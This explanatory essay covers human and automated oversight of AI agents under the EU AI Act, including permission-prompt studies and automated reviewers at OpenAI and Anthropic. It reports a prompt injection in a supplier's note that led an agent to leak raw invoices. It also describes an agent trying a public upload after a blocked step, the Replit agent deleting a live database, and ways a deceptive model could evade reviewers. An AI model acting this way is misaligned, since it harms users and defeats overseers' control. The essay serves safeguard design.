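The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight easily fails when someone has to check hundreds of requests, because they may stop reading them. Designers can borrow some rules for preventing this from cars, hospitals and factories, and researchers and AI companies have begun to test several of them on AI.

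### What Article 14 requires

The duty is in Article 14 of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
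- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar

A recruiter who uses software to rank job applicants, for example, has to know where the software is weak, notice when they are merely following the ranking, and be free to invite someone from the bottom of the list. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

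High-risk systems include some used in education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the start of the duties for these areas from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI in products that EU safety law already covers has until 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. An ordinary coding agent probably falls into neither group.

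*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that Article 14 requires someone who is able to override the system, so having a person present isn't enough. Similarly, under the European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, a company can't escape the high-risk category by adding a reviewer who can't actually overturn the output. How well the reviewer has to perform is less clear. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that there is no agreed standard of "safe enough" for judging whether oversight is effective.

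Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's clause on over-reliance is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. The clause places the duty on the provider, the company that makes the system. But over-reliance develops in the organisation that uses the system, the deployer, where workload and training also affect how carefully people check. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will simply add a notice about automation bias, and argue that this shouldn't count as compliance because the Act requires oversight to be effective.

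A breach would also be hard to prove. If a caseworker approves one wrong decision, a court can't easily tell whether they trusted the software too much or made an ordinary mistake. Showing over-reliance requires many decisions with a known right answer for each.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that such policies can do harm. He examined 41 of them and found that they expect people to do checks that the evidence suggests they can't do. The policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, and when that person misses an error, the agency and the vendor can blame the person. Green was writing about governments, but the case of Uber's test car in Tempe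 also fits this description.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before adopting it. They would have to show that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it in the way proposed, and the public would then have a say. Policy has mostly gone the other way. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American proposals too.

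Defenders of human oversight concede much of this. Melanie Fink, who teaches European law at Leiden, says that civil servants may be formally responsible for decisions they have neither the time nor the understanding to influence. But according to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), she thinks oversight can work if its goals are clear and people are good at the task. People are poor at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy and better at listening to someone affected by a decision. She also warns against cutting other safeguards because a person is involved. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise treats oversight as one of several layers of protection.

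That layer would be hard to leave out for AI agents. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues, nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so testing before release leaves gaps that someone or something has to cover while the agent runs.

Green's claim that people can't oversee these systems could be true of one arrangement and false of another. The Social Science Research Council describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that found overseers need knowledge of the system, a view of what it is doing, control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. A programmer facing a cryptic permission prompt has control but can't see much of what the system is doing. Green, quoted by the Ford School (2025), attributed the failure of oversight to overseers having many cases to review on a tight schedule, which an employer could change.

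### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

A permission prompt can look harmless when the action it describes isn't. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. The request doesn't show the problem, which lies in how the agent made the file.

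They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The action's exact details as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
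| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of arranging it around the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were about 8 percentage points lower than with the log, but the range was from 20 points lower to 4 points higher. Both fuller prompts took at least twice as long as the short one, and people found them much more tiring.

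These volunteers did far better than the testers in Anthropic's planted-command study, who refused 13.6% of the planted commands. Players of a browser game about approving an agent's commands also did far better, missing roughly one threat in three, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. The volunteers and players only had to judge requests, and dangerous requests were common, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done and saw one dangerous command in a session. Even so, the players missed 52.5% of attacks hidden behind a familiar script name, although the game's history log showed what the script contained.

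Green is therefore probably right about oversight as many people now practise it, but too pessimistic about what people can do under good conditions. Those conditions are rather artificial, though. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* notes that controlled studies in this field mostly use artificial checking tasks, and a 20-minute experiment doesn't show how people would perform over a working year.

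### Ask less often

The most obvious rule is to ask people to review fewer things. Doctors accept fewer reminders as the number per patient rises, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how this could affect oversight of an AI agent. The modelled reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the reviewer is sent every action, 57% of dangerous actions get through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions lowers that to 42%, even though the reviewer never sees some of the dangerous actions.

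That result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and Turan didn't test any people. The figures are also high because the automated system that rated each action's risk did poorly on the test set, which was mostly hard cases. But the model shows how adding review could make a system less safe.

When a system asks for approval less often, the actions a person doesn't see go ahead unless something else stops them. Asking less often may also fail to improve attention. In Yan's study of a simulated assistant, people who judged only ten actions approved 46% of the overreaching ones, compared with 40% among people who judged all 18. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, in which case cutting them to ten would have done little to reduce fatigue. Asking less often makes most sense where people would otherwise face hundreds of prompts.

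Many companies avoid large numbers of prompts by letting agents run for only a few steps at a time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 working systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. It also cites two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own. One needed people to review 39% of its work to reach a reliability target, and the other only 30%. Presumably the second was better at identifying its likely errors, so asking people less often depends on doing this well.

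### What a filter can and can't do

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, five of them harmful. If a person has to approve every action and catches 13.6% of the harmful ones, they stop an average of 0.7 of the five.

Suppose an automated reviewer screens the actions first and sends the person only the ones it flags. It wrongly flags 0.4% of the harmless actions, or 40, and misses 17% of the harmful ones, so it flags about four of the five. The person gets 44 requests, and about one in eleven is harmful, compared with one in 2,000 before. This arrangement stops more harm than before if the person catches more than about 16% of the harmful actions they see (0.68 ÷ 4.15).

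| Arrangement | Requests the person sees | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves everything, catches 13.6% | 10,000 | 0.7 |
| Filter first, person catches 15% | 44 | 0.6 |
| Filter first, person catches 45% | 44 | 1.9 |
| Filter first, person catches 76% | 44 | 3.1 |
| Filter blocks everything it flags | 0 | 4.2 |

These rates come from different tests. The 13.6% is from paid testers and planted commands, the 0.4% is from Anthropic employees' real work, and the 17% is from just 52 real cases of overreach. The 45% and 76% are the shares Hossain's volunteers caught with the worst and best prompts. The five harmful actions are invented. The uncertainty about the filter matters fairly little. If the filter missed 30% of harmful actions instead of 17%, the person would have to catch about 19%.

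The uncertainty about the person matters much more. Anthropic's testers refused about 15% of the planted commands that its automated reviewer would have blocked. If people judged the 44 flagged requests no better than that, the filter would cut their work from 45 hours (10,000 requests at 16 seconds each) to 24 minutes (44 requests with the fuller prompt), but it would stop slightly less harm than if they reviewed every request. It would stop more harm only if people used the saved time to examine the flagged requests more carefully.

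People would probably make better decisions about alarms if they could check them. In Manzey and colleagues' simulated chemical plant, one alarm in ten was real. When students couldn't check the alarms, they answered about 16% of them, which would roughly break even here. When they could check, they nearly always decided correctly. So a flagged request should come with an easy way to see what the action would do.

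On these figures, letting the filter block everything it flags would be even safer, but it would also block 40 harmless actions. The person would then be more useful for hearing appeals against wrong blocks than for approving actions. Neither arrangement stops the harmful action that the filter misses, because the person never sees it.

### Block, or find a safer way

Steering assistance prevented more crashes than warnings did, and drivers kept it on more often. The equivalent of steering assistance for an AI agent is a reviewer that stops a harmful action and lets the agent continue some other way. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how this works at OpenAI. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions by its coding agent, Codex, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no approval. An automated reviewer allowed 713 of the other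 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and turned to the user after the other three.

Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720. But when an agent looks for another way to do a task, the alternative isn't always safer. Anthropic describes a session in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic's reviewer caught this, but blocking an action helps only if the reviewer also catches any unsafe attempt that follows. OpenAI watches for agents trying to get round its reviewer and ends the run after repeated refusals.

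Some actions should trigger a hard stop, which the user can't override just by approving the action. In the hospital trial of a near-hard stop for warfarin, clinicians dropped far more orders, but four patients went without a drug they needed. Hard stops should therefore be few, and someone should be able to lift one quickly.

Anthropic's reviewer always blocks the agent from sending code or secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to do this anyway has to run the command personally or leave the reviewed mode. Running the command by hand bypasses the reviewer for that one action, while leaving the mode also removes the reviewer from everything the agent does next. It would be better if a colleague could approve the single action, as long as that colleague answers within minutes and isn't approving dozens of actions a day.

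### Sort by severity and reversibility

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. It always forbids certain actions, lets low-risk ones go ahead, and leaves the rest for a person to decide. Editing a file with a saved earlier version would go ahead, but emailing a customer list to a stranger would not, because nobody can take it back.

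Sorting an AI system's actions by risk directs people's attention to where a mistake would do serious harm, but someone has to define the categories. Broad categories block harmless work or let dangerous work through, and very fine ones take a lot of work to maintain. Hospitals have sorted drug warnings by severity for years, but reviews found no clear benefit.

The invoice example shows another weakness. A system would class sending a report to an approved auditor as low-risk unless it took the report's contents into account. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent has used to make each new file. In tests, it detected 89% of 120 forbidden actions, and blocking the ones it flagged cut the harmful effects of one agent from 43% to 5%. The monitor uses a record of what the agent did and ignores the agent's own description.

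Making more actions reversible may be easier than classifying them well. If an agent works on a copy of a database, nobody needs to judge each command, because mistakes don't damage the original. But working on a copy doesn't help if the agent sends a secret to someone else, because that can't be undone.

### Ask about things people can judge

Claude Code users reject plans far more often than commands, perhaps partly because people engage more with questions they understand. A plan also better matches what users know, which is what they want done.

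Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. The user in the invoice example would have approved "prepare the totals and send them to the auditor". Someone or something still has to check the later steps against the plan, and a person who has already approved it may be less inclined to do so.

A clearer presentation can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how people check an agent's work. Participants who saw a long display of every step missed small errors that mattered. With a new design that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt surer of their answers, but they weren't right meaningfully more often. Dissanayake and colleagues found that some people misread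 the evidence even when they had a fault in front of them.

A designer can't judge a prompt by asking users whether they like it. Hossain's fuller prompts reduced mistakes, but people also found them the most tiring. Such tiring prompts are acceptable for a few requests a day but unworkable for hundreds.

### Off switches that expire

Any override of an agent's checks should cover as little as possible, expire automatically and leave a record. Terrain alerts in Alaska stayed off because nothing turned them back on, and agents' permissions can stay in place for the same reason. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and nothing narrows it again. They cite the Replit coding agent, which deleted a live database in July 2025 after its settings had given it access to live data during development work. If that access had covered only a test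 copy, or had ended with the previous task, the agent couldn't have reached the data.

A short time limit brings back the interruptions, though, and people can learn to renew a permission as automatically as they once granted it. European drivers who dislike speed warnings turn them off every time they start the car. Tying the exception to a task, such as one release of a program, seems better because the user then has a reason to think about it when the task changes. The record helps the employer see what is happening, but a lawyer may later use it against the person who pressed the switch.

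Designers can also use the same record to find out what is wrong with the safeguard. Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative prompts push users into allowing everything. Similarly, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let the agent run any command that began with "python". One user had permanently approved a command that started a second agent with no checks. These users work at an AI company, so they probably understood the risk.

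A rising switch-off rate is therefore a good reason to investigate the prompts before blaming the users. But the rate isn't enough to identify the fault. In one study, doctors overrode allergy and kidney warnings about equally often, but were mostly right to do so only for the allergy warnings. A low rate can also mislead. The people in Yan's study who wrote their own rules felt in control while approving two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw, so they would have seen no reason to complain.

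### Work out what people gain by bypassing

Designers of factory machines assess before release what a worker would gain by bypassing a guard, and designers of agents could do the same. OpenAI's snapshot and Hossain's timings can be combined to estimate that gain. If a user had to answer 720 ordinary prompts at 16 seconds each, turning the checks off would save more than three hours. If only three requests reached the user, it would save less than two minutes, even at 33 seconds each, so almost nobody would have a reason to give up the protection.

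The comparison leaves out the largest gain for many users, being able to do something else while the agent works. Even with only three interruptions, the agent can sit idle all night if the first comes just after the user has gone to bed. Users would have less incentive to switch off the safeguard if the agent set the blocked step aside and continued with the rest.

The assessment also has to cover the tasks people actually do. A sandbox removes most prompts, but Anthropic notes that any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. A programmer whose work depends on an outside service gains little from a sandbox that blocks it, much as the lathe operators gained little from a safe mode that ran too slowly to do the job.

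### Test the reviewers

These rules are of little use unless someone measures whether people catch the dangerous requests. Airports test their baggage screeners with software that occasionally adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener spots it, and then tells the screener that the item was fictitious. Anthropic tested each person once in the same way, with a planted command.

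An employer would need to plant more than one dangerous request to test a reviewer, but 20 are enough to tell a poor reviewer from a fairly good one. A reviewer who catches half of dangerous requests has about a 2% chance of catching at least 15 of the 20, while one who catches 80% has about an 80% chance. In the worked example, adding four planted requests to every 44 flagged ones would also raise the share of dangerous requests from about one in eleven to one in six, which gives the reviewer more reason to keep looking.

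The test also has to include harmless requests, to expose reviewers who refuse everything. Testing takes up reviewers' time, and they may learn to recognize the planted requests. If those requests are all crude attempts to delete a hard disk, a high score is weak evidence that a reviewer would notice raw invoices in a report.

Such tests could help with the legal problem of proving over-reliance, because they provide many decisions with known answers. They work less well where people disagree about the answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss hiring software whose maker promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. If the software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. That breaks the maker's rule, but the overseer may think a difference of one person is fair, and a court may use a different test. An employer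 can therefore test reviewers with a planted applicant whose qualifications the software has plainly misread, but not with a borderline case, because there is no agreed answer to mark them against.

### How AI differs from an alarm

Unlike a smoke alarm, an AI system can give a convincing reason for a bad action. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports that people have trouble telling accurate output from inaccurate output, especially as the systems improve. People also sometimes "correct" output that was right. With AI agents, reviewers can partly avoid being misled by judging the action without the explanation. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer did worse on cases of overreach when it could also read the agent's messages and the results of its commands. The reviewer was a model, so people may respond differently. This approach doesn't work for legal or medical advice, where the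 explanation is much of what the person has to check.

An automated reviewer may also have the same blind spots as the agent. In March 2026 Anthropic was using one of its own models to review another, and OpenAI's reviewer is a separate copy of Codex. Two checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but 10% if they made the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues add that an attacker who can mislead the agent with hidden instructions may be able to mislead the reviewer in the same way.

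OpenAI's reviewer refused 99.3% of artificial attacks of the kinds most likely to leak secrets or run hostile code, and 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent went too far. But OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues say it shouldn't count as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. Adding a person doesn't help much either, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of what its reviewer missed. Limits that don't depend on anyone's judgment, such as withholding the password to the live database, seem the best protection against shared mistakes.

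The next objection is that people who rarely get a request will come to trust the system and lose the skill to judge it. The operator in Tempe had 73 uneventful trips on her route before the crash. Laux and Ruschemeier quote a European Parliament opinion warning that people miss chances to gain experience when a machine does the work. An agent has one advantage over a car, because it can wait at a prompt while the person thinks. Planted requests would give reviewers some practice, and programmers could do some tasks without the agent, but it is unclear how much that would help. The volunteers in Hossain's study took part for about 20 minutes and those in Yan's for about 11, so neither study can show how a reviewer's skill changes over a year.

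Finally, the companies that recommend fewer interruptions benefit from them. Anthropic says that business customers who use its reviewer complete about 25% more code changes than others, and an agent that works through the night is easier to sell than one that stops every few minutes. This doesn't make its test results wrong, and the same fatigue appeared among doctors and pilots, where coding-agent sales weren't a factor. But the commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the exact figures. People caught 45% of unsafe requests with the plainest prompt in Hossain's study and about two-thirds in the browser game, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. Those tasks were easier, and people still scored below the 89% that Anthropic reports for its reviewer, so a filter may well still be justified. An outside group could settle the question by giving people and the reviewer the same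 requests, including harmless ones, during ordinary work. Under Green's proposal, a government agency would have to produce such evidence before adopting the system.
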